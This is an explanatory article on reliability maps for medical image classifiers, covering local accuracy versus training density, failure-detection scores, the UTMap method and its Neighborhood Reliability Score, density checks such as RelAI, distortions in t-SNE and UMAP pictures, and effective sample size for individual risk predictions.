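# Estimating where a medical image model is reliable from feature-space density and sparse data

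## What a reliability map claims

A reliability map gives an expected accuracy for each place in the space in which an image classifier arranges its images. In medicine, the classifier is a neural network that outputs a diagnosis for each image, such as a chest X-ray, a photograph of a skin lesion, a microscope slide or a scan. Developers usually report only the network's average accuracy over a whole test set, but a clinician needs to know whether the network is likely to be right about one patient's image. Schulam and Saria (2019) point out in *Can You Trust This Prediction?* that a model with a low average error can still make large errors on some types of input. Researchers draw reliability maps to estimate how accurate the network is on images like the patient's. Whether a map can do this depends on whether predictions really are accurate wherever training images are plentiful, and on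 how many patients with known diagnoses one needs to measure accuracy in a single place.

### From one image to a place on the map

Suppose a dermatologist photographs a dark spot through a dermatoscope, a magnifier for skin, and feeds the photograph to a neural network. The network's layers reduce the image to a list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand, and a last layer uses that list to compute a score for each possible diagnosis. The list is the image's feature vector, and the space of all such lists is the feature space. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the network as two functions applied in sequence: a feature extractor that turns the image x into features z, and a classification layer that turns z into scores. The vector z is the photograph's location in feature space. Which photographs are near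 it depends on the network, since another network would arrange the same photographs differently.

The local accuracy at z is the probability that the prediction is correct, given that location:

a(z) = P(ŷ = y | features = z),

where y is the true diagnosis and ŷ the predicted one. The classification layer receives nothing except z, so every image at z gets the same prediction. Local accuracy is therefore just the share of patients at that location who have the diagnosis that the network outputs. If seven in ten of them have a harmless mole and three have melanoma, and the output is "mole", then a(z) = 0.7. Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, define a more general quantity, competence, as the probability that the error on an input stays below a tolerance that the user picks. With an error that is simply right or wrong, competence at an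 input is the chance of a correct prediction there.

The training density p(z) measures how thickly the training images lie around z, regardless of their diagnoses. If we add ten thousand more photographs of the same ambiguous spots but keep the network fixed, p(z) rises while accuracy on those spots stays at seven in ten. Density is indirectly connected to accuracy because the training images determine the network's boundaries between diagnoses, which may be badly placed in regions with few examples. The way training tends to go therefore gives us reason to expect lower accuracy where the data are sparse, but the definitions of density and accuracy don't guarantee it.

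Overall test-set accuracy combines local accuracy, a(z), with the density of the tested patients, q(z). It is the integral of a(z)q(z) over the feature space, so each region counts in proportion to its share of the patients. A region with 2% of the patients can lower overall accuracy by at most two percentage points, even if the network is wrong about every one of them.

Rajendran and LeVine's own score keeps familiarity and accuracy in separate factors. For right-or-wrong errors it reduces to

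P(correct | x) ≥ P(D | x) · p(ŷ | x, D),

where D is the event that the image comes from the training distribution, and the last factor is the probability that an auxiliary classifier assigns to the predicted diagnosis. With 0.9 for the first factor and 0.8 for the second, the bound is 0.72. The product is only a lower bound because Rajendran and LeVine count the network as wrong on every image from outside the training distribution. They adopt this as a precaution, on the assumption that training data alone cannot reveal how the network does out there. It may do quite well.

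### Four combinations of density and accuracy

Since density and accuracy are different quantities, a location can combine them in four ways.

Developers hope for regions where data are dense and the model is accurate, and tumour tissue under the microscope comes close to this. *CANDOR* (Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn, 2026) measures how often, for an image that shows a finding, the five most similar images without the finding are more similar on average than the five most similar images with it. The rate would be 50% if the features carried no information about the finding. On small tiles cut from tissue slides, the best networks had a rate of 2.7%. A new tumour tile is therefore usually closer to other tumour tiles than to tumour-free ones, which makes it easy to classify.

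A model can also be inaccurate where the feature space is dense. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues show a chest X-ray of a patient with pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall, whose five nearest neighbours in feature space are all X-rays of other patients without it. The image lies near familiar ones, but a rule that copied their diagnosis would miss the condition. With skin lesions, some errors may come from the images themselves. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained networks of five designs on a public collection of dermatoscope images, rotating which images they held back, and picked out images that all the networks got wrong. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then looked at 190 of these and at 80 that every network had got right. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement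 with the recorded diagnosis was 0.61 on the images the networks got right and 0.08 on those they got wrong. The study did not measure density, but the misclassified images came from the same collection as the training images, so their source would not have marked them as unusual.

A model can be accurate on an image even where training data is sparse. For example, an old portable machine might produce an oddly exposed X-ray of a patient whose lung has completely collapsed. Few training images resemble it, but the collapse is so obvious that the network places the image far from its decision boundary, on the correct side.

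People who worry about using a model in a new hospital usually have the sparse and inaccurate case in mind. *Tutorial* (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019), a short guide to safe and reliable machine learning, cites a model that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays well on data from its training hospital but significantly worse at two other hospital networks. Other hospitals have different machines and patients, so many of their X-rays plausibly fell in thinly covered places, although the drop in accuracy does not prove it.

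### Where the accuracy figures have to come from

A modern network's accuracy near a new patient can't be estimated by finding the most similar training images, whose diagnoses are known, and counting how many the network gets right. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced all the labels in a training set with random ones and trained the usual networks in the usual way. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but their error on new images from a ten-class set of everyday photographs was 90%, the same as guessing. A map based on those training images would have shown 100% accuracy everywhere when the true accuracy was 10% everywhere. With the real labels, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) recounts, the same networks reach low error on both training and new images, so low training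 error doesn't show whether a network has learned anything that carries over to the next patient.

A map therefore needs labelled held-out cases, which are images with known diagnoses that were not used in training. No two images share the same location, so in practice the estimate of a(z) is the network's accuracy on the k held-out cases nearest to z. This assumes that accuracy changes little across the neighbourhood, and the estimate is imprecise when k is small.

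Two principles for judging a single prediction combine density and accuracy. Under the density principle, the new case should be similar to the training data. Under the local fit principle, the model should have done well on the cases most similar to the new one. Schulam and Saria trace these principles to work by Leonard and colleagues in 1992, Saria and Subbaswamy proposed them as an audit for deployed models, and Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, turned them into a procedure for clinical data. Nicora and colleagues call a prediction reliable only if it passes both checks. They allow the similar cases to come from either the training set or a separate validation set drawn from the same distribution. This choice matters a great deal for a deep network, because a local fit check against images the network has memorised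 will nearly always succeed.

They tried the procedure on intensive care records, with a classifier that predicted death in hospital. They trained the classifier only on men and tested it on 3,166 patients, most of them women. The procedure classed 1,424 patients as reliable under both principles, and the published table shows no wrong predictions among them. Only eight of those patients died, against 478 in the whole test set, so the procedure mostly picked out people whose survival was easy to predict. The missed deaths in the table also add up to ten fewer than the total, which makes the perfect score a little uncertain. The classifier's predictions were correct for 73% of the patients whom the procedure flagged as unreliable. A flag means that errors are more common among similar patients, but most flagged predictions can still be correct.

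### Measures of doubt and how to score them

A prediction can be uncertain because the data are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because there are too few of them (epistemic uncertainty). The blurred photographs in the skin study are noisy because they lack the detail that would separate one diagnosis from another, and more photographs of the same quality would not restore it. More data would help with a rare disease that has only a dozen training images. Low density is a sign of scarcity but carries no information about noise, which is one reason a model can be inaccurate in a dense region of feature space.

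Softmax confidence is the measure of doubt that takes the least computation. The softmax function raises e to the power of each class score and divides each result by their sum, so the outputs add up to one. The highest output is the confidence. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the confidence is 88%. Doubling the scores to 4 and 0 raises it to 98%, though the predicted class is the same. Training can therefore inflate the confidence without making the network more accurate.

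Other methods measure how much the model's prediction varies. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through the network many times, switching off a different random part of the network each time, and measures the spread of the outputs. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) used 50 runs per image in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Ensemble methods train several networks separately and measure how much their outputs disagree. Both approaches rest on the idea that a prediction is less trustworthy if a slightly different network would have made a different one.

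Distance measures work on the features directly. The commonest is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

d² = (z − μ) Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)ᵀ,

where μ is the centre of a class in feature space and Σ describes how its training images spread in each direction. A step in a direction in which the class varies widely counts for less than an equal step in a direction in which it hardly varies. The score for an image is its distance to the nearest class.

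Researchers use all these scores for two tasks that Jaeger and colleagues insist on separating. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies images that come from a different distribution than the training images. Failure detection identifies wrong predictions, wherever the image came from. Flagging the X-ray from the old portable machine is a success for OOD detection but a false alarm for failure detection, because the diagnosis was correct. A clinician mostly needs failure detection. Many papers state that aim but test their scores only on OOD detection, which is Jaeger and colleagues' main complaint.

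Both tasks are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect score is 100%. In failure detection, the positive cases are the wrong predictions. For the errors of chest X-ray classifiers, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues report an average AUROC of 86.8% for softmax confidence, 75.9% for an ensemble and 65.9% for Mahalanobis distance, which suggests that distance from the training data does not track error closely. Distance can also fail to detect unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Most of the features that distinguish dogs had not been useful in training, so the dogs landed among the cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated unfamiliar from familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%. A disease absent from the training data could likewise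 land among cases of a familiar disease, in a region that looks dense.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence leaves it unchanged, even though the confidences no longer represent the same probabilities. A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of everyday photographs, reports a mean confidence of 98.1% for a classifier that was right 92.4% of the time. This kind of overconfidence is common. Good calibration is not enough either, because a classifier with 85% accuracy that assigned 85% confidence to every image would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone choose which predictions to double-check.

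### Three tests of an honest map

A map of local accuracy predicts how often the model will be correct on new patients. Its makers should build it from one group of labelled held-out cases and test it on another. Where the map shows 90%, about 90% of the new predictions should be correct, and regions with low figures should contain a disproportionate share of the errors. To add information, the map must also predict errors better than softmax confidence, which the model already outputs and which Jaeger and colleagues found to be the best performer overall in their comparison.

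A reliability map should also show how uncertain its accuracy estimates are. An accuracy of 90% may be based on ten held-out cases or on a thousand, and showing both in the same colour would mislead readers. The map should stay blank where there are no labelled held-out cases nearby, even if there are many training images.

Finally, clinicians have to read the map correctly. Suppose it shows 90% at the location of an X-ray that the network labels "no pneumothorax". This means that about one in ten such patients does have a pneumothorax. A hurried reader could mistake the 90% for the chance of disease, or assume that the network is reliable wherever the map is crowded. Only experiments with clinicians can show whether they make these mistakes and whether the map leads them to overrule the network in the right cases.

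## UTMap: a two-dimensional map of a classifier's errors

UTMap plots a medical image classifier's correct and wrong predictions on a flat map and gives a reliability score to any new image placed on it. Souza e Silva and de Carvalho, of the University of São Paulo, described the method in *UTMap*, a paper for a Brazilian conference on artificial intelligence in September 2025. It has both parts of a reliability map, a picture and a number for each location, so we can check it against the requirements for an honest map.

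### How an image gets its place

The classifier is ResNet-18, a widely used image network with 18 layers. Souza e Silva and de Carvalho start from a version trained on everyday photographs, train it further on medical images for five or ten passes through the data, and then freeze it so its predictions no longer change. A second, much smaller network draws the map. Its input is the output of the classifier's last convolutional layer, where the features still show roughly where in the image each pattern was.

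Before extracting the features, they randomly shift, shear and rotate each image, with rotations of up to 25 degrees. A slight tilt makes some of the classifier's correct predictions wrong or uncertain, which shows that those predictions were fragile. The changes are mild because a stronger distortion could damage the part of the image that contains the tumour.

Each altered image then gets one of three pseudo-labels, depending on the classifier's prediction. If class 0 is "no tumour" and class 1 is "tumour", one pseudo-label is for images correctly classified as "no tumour", another is for images correctly classified as "tumour", and the third is for all wrong predictions. A missed tumour and a false alarm therefore get the same pseudo-label.

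The small network has two outputs, a guess at the pseudo-label and a pair of coordinates on the map. Its training minimises

L = λ · Σ max(0, m + D(e, c_own) − D(e, c_other)) + L_softmax,

where e is an image's position, c_own is the centre of its own group, c_other is the nearest centre of another group, D is the squared distance and m is a margin. With a margin of 1, an image at squared distance 4 from its own centre and 9 from the nearest other centre adds nothing to the sum, because 1 + 4 − 9 is negative. If the other centre were at squared distance 2, the image would add 3, and training would push it towards its own group. The centres move as well, after every batch of images. The last term is the usual penalty for guessing the wrong pseudo-label, and λ, which Souza e Silva and de Carvalho set to 0.1, reduces the weight of the distance term.

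The small network learns from the classifier's training images. This is a weakness because the classifier will usually make fewer mistakes on them than on new patients, even after the shifts and rotations, which its own training also included. Labelled held-out cases would supply more realistic errors, but a collection of a few hundred images leaves few cases to hold out.

### The Neighborhood Reliability Score

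The number that goes with the map is the Neighborhood Reliability Score, or NRS. It compares two distances on the map. One is from the new image to the nearest training case whose true diagnosis matches the predicted one, and the other is to the nearest training case with a different diagnosis. If r is the first distance divided by the second, then

NRS = 1 / (1 + r).

An image scores close to 1 if it is right beside a case with the predicted diagnosis and far from any case with a different one. It scores 0.5 if it is midway between the two.

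Souza e Silva and de Carvalho tested only how well the score ranks predictions. A score of 0.75 does not mean that 75% of such predictions are correct, though the scale makes it easy to read the score as a probability. The score also depends on just two training cases, so a single mislabelled one can change it completely.

Using true diagnoses to find the neighbours causes another difficulty, because the map was trained on pseudo-labels. If most of the classifier's errors are missed tumours, the map's error region will be full of patients who have tumours. When the classifier outputs "tumour" for a new image that lands there, the nearest case with a matching diagnosis will be very close, so the score will be high even though the image is surrounded by errors. If missed tumours and false alarms are equally common, scores in the error region will scatter around 0.5, depending on which kind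 of error is nearest.

The formula is a rescaled version of an older one. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, defined a trust score t, which is the distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the predicted class. This is the same ratio upside down, t = 1/r, so

NRS = 1 / (1 + 1/t) = t / (1 + t).

A trust score of 3 becomes an NRS of 0.75, and a trust score of 1 becomes 0.5. Because t/(1 + t) always rises with t, if both scores use the same training cases and distances, they rank any set of predictions in the same order and have identical AUROCs. UTMap's contribution is therefore the space in which it measures the distances. Jiang and colleagues allow any representation of the data, and UTMap uses two coordinates that a network has learned in order to separate errors from correct predictions.

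### Patients who are far from everyone

A ratio of distances does not show how large the distances are. A patient at distance 1 from the nearest case with the predicted diagnosis and 3 from the nearest other case has r = 1/3 and an NRS of 0.75. A patient at distances of 100 and 300 has the same score, although the nearest training case is 100 times as far away.

Distances of 100 and 300 are only possible if the two training cases are at least 200 apart, but the problem also occurs on a more compact map. If one case of each diagnosis lies 10 units apart, a patient between them, 2.5 units from the first and 7.5 from the second, scores 0.75. So does a patient 5 units beyond the first case, on the side away from the second, with distances of 5 and 15. At 100 units beyond the first case, the distances are 100 and 110 and the score drops to 0.52. A patient among the training cases who is almost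 equally close to both diagnoses would also score 0.52, so the score doesn't show whether a patient is a borderline case or unlike anyone in the training set.

The trust score includes a density filter, which removes outlying training cases but does not detect unfamiliar images. For each class, the filter discards a chosen fraction of the training cases, starting with those farthest from their tenth-nearest neighbour in that class. The remaining cases serve as the reference points for measuring distance. This stops one stray training case from making a wrong prediction look well supported. The filter does not limit how far a new patient can be from the reference points, so distances of 100 and 300 still give a trust score of 3. NRS has no filter. Neither score can replace a separate check for unfamiliar images.

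A diagnosis can be wrong even when its trust score is high and it falls in a dense region. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a high score means that the classifier probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best one possible given the features. They note that even the Bayes-optimal classifier can have a high error rate in some regions. It would have a high error rate on the ambiguous spots that are melanoma in three patients out of ten, for example.

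Their experiments also suggest caution about using the trust score on images. On five small tabular datasets, the score separated right from wrong predictions better than the classifiers' own confidence did. On pictures of handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday objects, it gave little or no improvement, and they call the outcome for a collection with 100 classes "essentially a negative result". They tried several network layers and also compressed the features to 20 dimensions, which made little difference. They left the density filter out of the image tests and found no gain from choosing its setting by cross-validation.

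UTMap might do better because its two dimensions come from training on the classifier's errors, whereas Jiang and colleagues' compression kept the directions in which the features varied most.

### Results on three collections

Souza e Silva and de Carvalho tested UTMap on 3,264 magnetic resonance (MRI) images for brain cancer, 780 ultrasound images for breast cancer and 2,279 computed tomography (CT) images for Covid-19. They compared NRS at failure detection with softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs per image, and an ensemble of five networks.

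| Collection | Measure | NRS | Softmax confidence | Ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | AUROC | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.86 ± 0.12 | 0.85 ± 0.12 | 0.91 ± 0.02 |
| Brain MRI | AUPR for errors | 0.71 ± 0.20 | 0.37 ± 0.12 | 0.49 ± 0.22 | 0.41 ± 0.06 |
| Brain MRI | False alarms | 0.09 ± 0.12 | 0.22 ± 0.14 | 0.25 ± 0.19 | 0.34 ± 0.07 |
| Breast ultrasound | AUROC | 0.85 ± 0.08 | 0.87 ± 0.05 | 0.88 ± 0.08 | 0.89 ± 0.06 |
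| Breast ultrasound | AUPR for errors | 0.60 ± 0.19 | 0.56 ± 0.11 | 0.54 ± 0.17 | 0.48 ± 0.20 |
| Breast ultrasound | False alarms | 0.42 ± 0.19 | 0.37 ± 0.13 | 0.44 ± 0.22 | 0.43 ± 0.20 |
| Covid-19 CT | AUROC | 0.89 ± 0.03 | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.90 ± 0.04 | 0.56 ± 0.02 |
| Covid-19 CT | AUPR for errors | 0.51 ± 0.13 | 0.39 ± 0.14 | 0.31 ± 0.10 | 0.51 ± 0.04 |
| Covid-19 CT | False alarms | 0.37 ± 0.15 | 0.48 ± 0.17 | 0.44 ± 0.09 | 0.92 ± 0.03 |

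AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is high when most of the predictions a score flags are errors, and a random score has an AUPR roughly equal to the classifier's error rate. "False alarms" is the share of correct predictions a doctor would have to review to catch 95% of the wrong ones, so lower is better.

NRS does well on the brain images, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.86 for softmax confidence and the fewest false alarms. On breast ultrasound its AUROC of 0.85 is the lowest of the four, just below softmax confidence at 0.87, and on the CT images it is within 0.01 of softmax confidence. It has the best AUPR on the first two collections and ties for the best on the third. A reader who cares mostly about how many flags are real errors could reasonably prefer NRS, but the differences on ultrasound are much smaller than the spreads.

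The spreads also matter for the brain result, where softmax confidence varied by 0.12 from run to run, more than its average deficit of 0.10. If NRS beat it in every run, the advantage would be convincing despite the overlap, but the paper gives only averages. It also omits the classifiers' accuracy, and therefore how many errors each method had to find. A fifth of the ultrasound collection is 156 images. If the classifier were right on 90% of them, each run would contain about 16 errors, too few to put even one in most cells of a divided map.

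The paper does not mention splitting the training and test data by patient. If neighbouring slices from one person's scan ended up in both sets, a test image could have a near-duplicate in the training data, which would benefit a score that measures distance to training cases more than the other scores.

The ultrasound result fits an earlier finding by Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022). *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* compared nine confidence scores, including the trust score, on six medical image collections, and none of the more advanced methods consistently beat softmax confidence. One collection was the same set of 780 breast ultrasound images, also classified with a ResNet-18, but into three classes (normal, benign and malignant) instead of UTMap's two. UTMap would need to beat softmax confidence on more than one collection to overturn that finding.

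All of UTMap's test images came from the same collections as its training images. Souza e Silva and de Carvalho did not test it on scans from another hospital, where patients far from all the training data would be more common, and they did not show the map to clinicians. They left diagnoses with more than two classes to future work, because how to define the pseudo-labels is less clear when a classifier can be wrong in many ways.

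### Errors inside the dense clusters

On the map, some misclassified images fell deep inside crowded regions of correct predictions. Souza e Silva and de Carvalho suggest that these may be outliers or mislabelled images, or that the classifier's features don't distinguish them from the images around them.

If the recorded diagnosis is wrong, the classifier may have been right, and someone should correct the label. If the features are inadequate, the error is real and a better map will not remove it. The small network receives only the classifier's features, so two images with identical features get identical positions, whatever their diagnoses. If a scan with a tumour has the same features as a hundred healthy scans, the classifier outputs "healthy", the map puts the scan among the healthy cases, and its NRS is close to 1, which gives the doctor little reason to look again. The same would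 happen with the chest X-ray of a collapsed lung whose five nearest neighbours all lacked the condition.

Some correct predictions also landed near the error region, where they would cause false alarms. Souza e Silva and de Carvalho attribute their position to the random shifts and rotations, which can make the prediction for an easy image uncertain.

They also coloured the map by entropy, a measure of how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. Entropy rises gradually towards the error region. With two classes, entropy follows directly from softmax confidence. A confidence of 50% gives the maximum of 1 bit, and 90% gives about 0.47 bits. The colours therefore show only information that the classifier had already provided. The map helps a doctor only to the extent that a position on it predicts errors that the confidence does not.

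### Adding a check for density

RelAI, a tool from a group at the University of Pavia, uses a separate check for patients far from the training data. It works on tables of clinical data and has not been shown to work on images. *Evaluation of Predictive Reliability to Foster Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2024) describes how RelAI implements both the density principle and the local fit principle without giving the user the training data, which hospitals often cannot share.

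RelAI checks density with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a patient's record and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder learns only from training patients, so it usually reconstructs similar patients well and unusual ones badly. RelAI calls a prediction unreliable when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. A patient at distances of 100 and 300 would probably fail this check, regardless of the ratio.

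To assess local fit, RelAI uses a second classifier, the proxy model, as a stand-in for the training data. Its developers create synthetic patients by adding random noise to real ones, and label each one reliable if the original classifier is accurate enough on the nearest training patients. The proxy learns these labels, and the hospital receives only the proxy. The labels still depend on accuracy in the training set, which is little help with a deep network that has memorised its training images.

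On artificial data with two features, the density check flagged 938 of the 1,200 patients whom the researchers had placed away from the training data. The classifier's balanced accuracy, its average accuracy over the two classes, was 86% on the predictions that RelAI accepted and 68% on those it rejected. The corresponding figures were 77% and 71% for an uncertainty-based method, and 78% and 73% for the researchers' earlier procedure. The other methods mostly had trouble with the displaced patients.

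For their test on real patients, Peracchio and colleagues trained a classifier to predict worsening disability in multiple sclerosis, using only patients diagnosed within 500 days of their first symptoms. They then tested it on 202 patients, 165 of whom had waited longer for a diagnosis. They withheld the length of the delay from both the classifier and the autoencoder. With the density check alone, RelAI flagged 140 predictions as unreliable, and the classifier did considerably better on the other 62.

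The flagged patients had typically waited longer, with a median of 1,476 days against about 870. Yet at least three-quarters of the accepted patients had also waited more than 500 days, which put them outside the intended training range too. The classifier could still be useful for some of them because they resembled the training patients in other ways. RelAI also flagged some groups more than others, rejecting the predictions for all five patients who were not Caucasian. Five is a small number, but a hospital would want to know about such a pattern. The published version, *RelAI* (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), likewise reports higher accuracy among the accepted predictions and links acceptance to sex, residence and eye symptoms.

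*End-User Confidence in Artificial Intelligence-Based Predictions Applied to Biomedical Data* (Peracchio and Nicora, 2025) describes a related method that avoids running an autoencoder for each patient. It precomputes which regions of the feature space are far from the training data and stores the result in a compact form that gives an answer in under 0.2 milliseconds. Peracchio and Nicora report close agreement with earlier methods, which makes theirs a fast substitute, but agreement between two density checks does not show that either one finds wrong diagnoses.

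*Benchmarking Methods for Pointwise Reliability* (Correia, Paredes and colleagues, 2025) tests density against local fit more clearly. It also uses tabular data: laboratory results, age and sex from an Indonesian hospital. A logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of these values, predicted whether a patient needed inpatient care. It was trained on 3,970 patients and was right for 73% of the other 442. Correia and colleagues scored each prediction between 0 and 1 with several methods, sorted the scores into ten intervals, and repeated everything ten times with different random splits.

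The combined method multiplies three factors. The first, density, is based on the number of training patients within a fixed distance, up to nine. The second is the share of those neighbours whose true label matches the new prediction, and the third is the share for whom the model makes that same prediction. With nine neighbours, six matching labels and nine matching predictions, the score is 1 × 6/9 × 1 = 0.67. A patient with no neighbours scores 0, so this method, unlike NRS, takes remoteness into account.

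The following error rates are for predictions of outpatient care, the commoner outcome. The average number of predictions per run is in brackets.

| Method | Error rate, scores up to 0.1 | Error rate, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtractive clustering (size of the patient's cluster) | 30% (299) | 24% (25) |
| DBSCAN (size of the patient's dense cluster) | 28% (214) | 26% (63) |
| Number of nearby patients with the predicted label | 33% (56) | 21% (127) |
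| Density, label agreement and model agreement | 39% (65) | 8% (25) |

Belonging to a large cluster made almost no difference to the error rate. Counting nearby patients with the predicted label helped a little more, but about a fifth of the predictions with the highest scores were still wrong, because the count leaves out neighbours with the opposite label. The error rate fell to 8% only when the score accounted for how well the neighbours' labels agreed. Correia and colleagues did not run the combined score without its density factor, so we cannot tell how much density contributed. The 8% is also only about two errors in 25 predictions per run. For predictions of inpatient care, the top interval had no errors, but it held only 1.2 patients on average.

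These results probably overstate how well neighbours would work in UTMap. The distances here are between laboratory values, which were not learned from the patients' labels. In UTMap, both the classifier's features and the map are learned from the training cases' labels, so those cases will tend to form tidier groups than new patients do.

### What a flat picture does to distance and density

A two-dimensional map also cannot preserve all the distances among points in hundreds of dimensions. The two most popular methods for drawing such maps, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed mainly to keep close neighbours together.

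The method t-SNE turns the distances from each image into probabilities of being its neighbour:

p(j | i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²),

where d_ij is the distance between images i and j, and k runs over all the images except i. It then arranges the points on the plane so that their neighbour probabilities there come out as similar as possible. The width σ_i differs from image to image. The algorithm chooses a large width where images are sparse and a small one where they are dense, so that each image has about the same effective number of neighbours. Much of the difference between dense and sparse regions disappears before the drawing begins. UMAP makes a comparable local adjustment.

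*ScaleMAP* (2026) demonstrates the effect with artificial data. Three round clouds had the same number of points but different spreads, so their densities differed. UMAP drew them the same size. Three crosses covered equal areas in the original data but had different numbers of points, and UMAP drew the ones with more points larger. It also shortened a thin bridge of points between two clouds. DensMAP, a variant designed to preserve density, recovered the relative sizes of the round clouds and the bridge but badly distorted the crosses. Someone who judged the amount of training data by how crowded a UMAP picture looks would have misjudged both the clouds and the crosses.

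t-SNE and UMAP can also distort distances. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that the relative positions and sizes of clusters in their pictures may not match those in the original space. On 25,000 images from standard collections of handwritten digits and clothing, *EmbedOR* (2025) finds that both methods place some images far apart that were originally close together. A patient with many close neighbours in feature space can therefore look isolated in the picture.

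The algorithm may produce much of the apparent clustering. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) considers 200 points that are all equally far from one another and so form no clusters. Tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the points produced very different pictures with both t-SNE and UMAP. A real single-cell dataset and an imitation whose points were nearly equidistant also gave similar UMAP pictures. Adding a single point could destroy the cluster structure in a t-SNE picture, while UMAP was less sensitive to one such point but changed considerably with several. Correia and colleagues use t-SNE pictures to confirm that highly rated patients lie among others with the same label, but the error rates are much stronger evidence than the pictures.

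UTMap's small network can place a new patient on the map without moving the others, which standard t-SNE can't do. But its loss function pulls each of three groups towards a centre, regardless of how spread out the group was in feature space. A crowded area on the map therefore shows that the network assigned many images to one group, not that the training data were dense in that part of feature space. An image of a disease absent from the training set could easily land in the middle of a crowded area.

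Pezzotti and Kustra (2022) propose a t-SNE map of clinical records in *Facilitating Interpretability of Classification Model*, a patent application from the electronics company Philips. Colour on the map indicates the predicted class, and stronger colour indicates greater certainty. Their example has 33 values per patient. They suggest that a clinician could use a new patient's position on the map to decide whether to trust the model.

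Real patients cover only part of such a map, so the design fills the gaps with synthetic ones. For each pixel, the software averages the records of nearby patients on the map, giving closer patients more weight, and runs the model on the result. A pixel between a 30-year-old man and a 70-year-old woman might represent a 50-year-old who is half male. The model outputs a class and a certainty for this record as it would for any other, and these determine the pixel's colour.

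The design can also show the training patients' known diagnoses as symbols on top of the colours, which would help a clinician notice where the model was wrong. But the strength of the colour depends on the model's own certainty, not on the share of patients it diagnosed correctly. If the model is overconfident about unfamiliar patients, the map would show strong colours in empty areas that should be left blank.

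## How many similar patients an accuracy estimate needs

To leave sparse regions blank on a map of a model's accuracy, one must decide how few cases are too few. Statisticians at Leiden University Medical Center have a partial answer for predicted risks, the effective sample size, which expresses the evidence behind one patient's prediction as a number of patients. *Effective sample size* (Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues, 2023) defined it for regression models, and *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues, 2025) extended it to machine learning. Local accuracy needs a separate count, because a precise estimate of a patient's risk doesn't make the outcome predictable.

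### From a standard error to a number of patients

Suppose a model predicts that a patient has a 20% risk of dying within 30 days, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The standard error measures how much the prediction would vary if the model were trained on different samples of the same size from the same population.

Without a model, we could estimate the same risk by following n patients identical to this one and counting the deaths. Each outcome is 1 or 0 and has variance p(1 − p), where p is the true risk, so the average of n independent outcomes has variance p(1 − p)/n. The effective sample size is the n that makes this variance equal to the variance of the model's prediction p̂:

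p(1 − p)/n_eff = Var(p̂), and therefore n_eff = p(1 − p)/Var(p̂).

Since p is unknown, we substitute the prediction p̂. For our patient, this gives 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.05² = 0.16/0.0025 = 64. The prediction is as uncertain as a death rate observed in 64 identical patients, even if the training set contained thousands.

The same arithmetic can convert a published interval into an effective sample size. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025), an online calculator for head injuries estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability for a hypothetical 54-year-old, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 5.5 percentage points and the effective sample size is about 80.

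Patients unlike the training data have a lower effective sample size. For ordinary linear regression, the formula Thomassen and colleagues derive is roughly n/(1 + d²), where n is the number of training patients and d is the new patient's Mahalanobis distance from their centre. With 1,000 training patients, a new patient at the centre has an effective sample size of about 1,000, and one at distance 3 has about 100.

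Models with many inputs also have lower effective sample sizes. Thomassen and colleagues show that in linear regression, the harmonic mean of the training patients' effective sample sizes equals the number of training patients divided by the number of parameters. The harmonic mean is an average dominated by small values. For a plain linear model fitted to 500 image features from 5,000 patients, it would be about 10.

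### Five models of the same heart attacks

Thomassen and colleagues compared five kinds of model on data from GUSTO, a large trial of heart attack treatments in which 7% of the patients died within 30 days. They trained each model on the 23,034 American patients to predict these deaths from 15 variables, such as age, pulse and blood pressure. On 17,796 patients from other countries, all five models had AUROCs of 82% or 83%. The effective sample sizes for the American patients varied much more between models.

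| Model | Smallest | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 12 | 2,532 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net (regression with weights shrunk towards zero) | 59 | 1,930 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost (a sum of many small decision trees) | 3 | 353 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 2 | 193 | 942 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 1 | 4 | 1,643 |

For a patient with a predicted risk of 7%, an effective sample size of 2,532 corresponds to a standard error of half a percentage point, and one of 193 to 1.8 points. With an effective sample size of 4, the standard error is almost 13 points, larger than the risk itself, even though the model had more than 20,000 training patients and a respectable AUROC.

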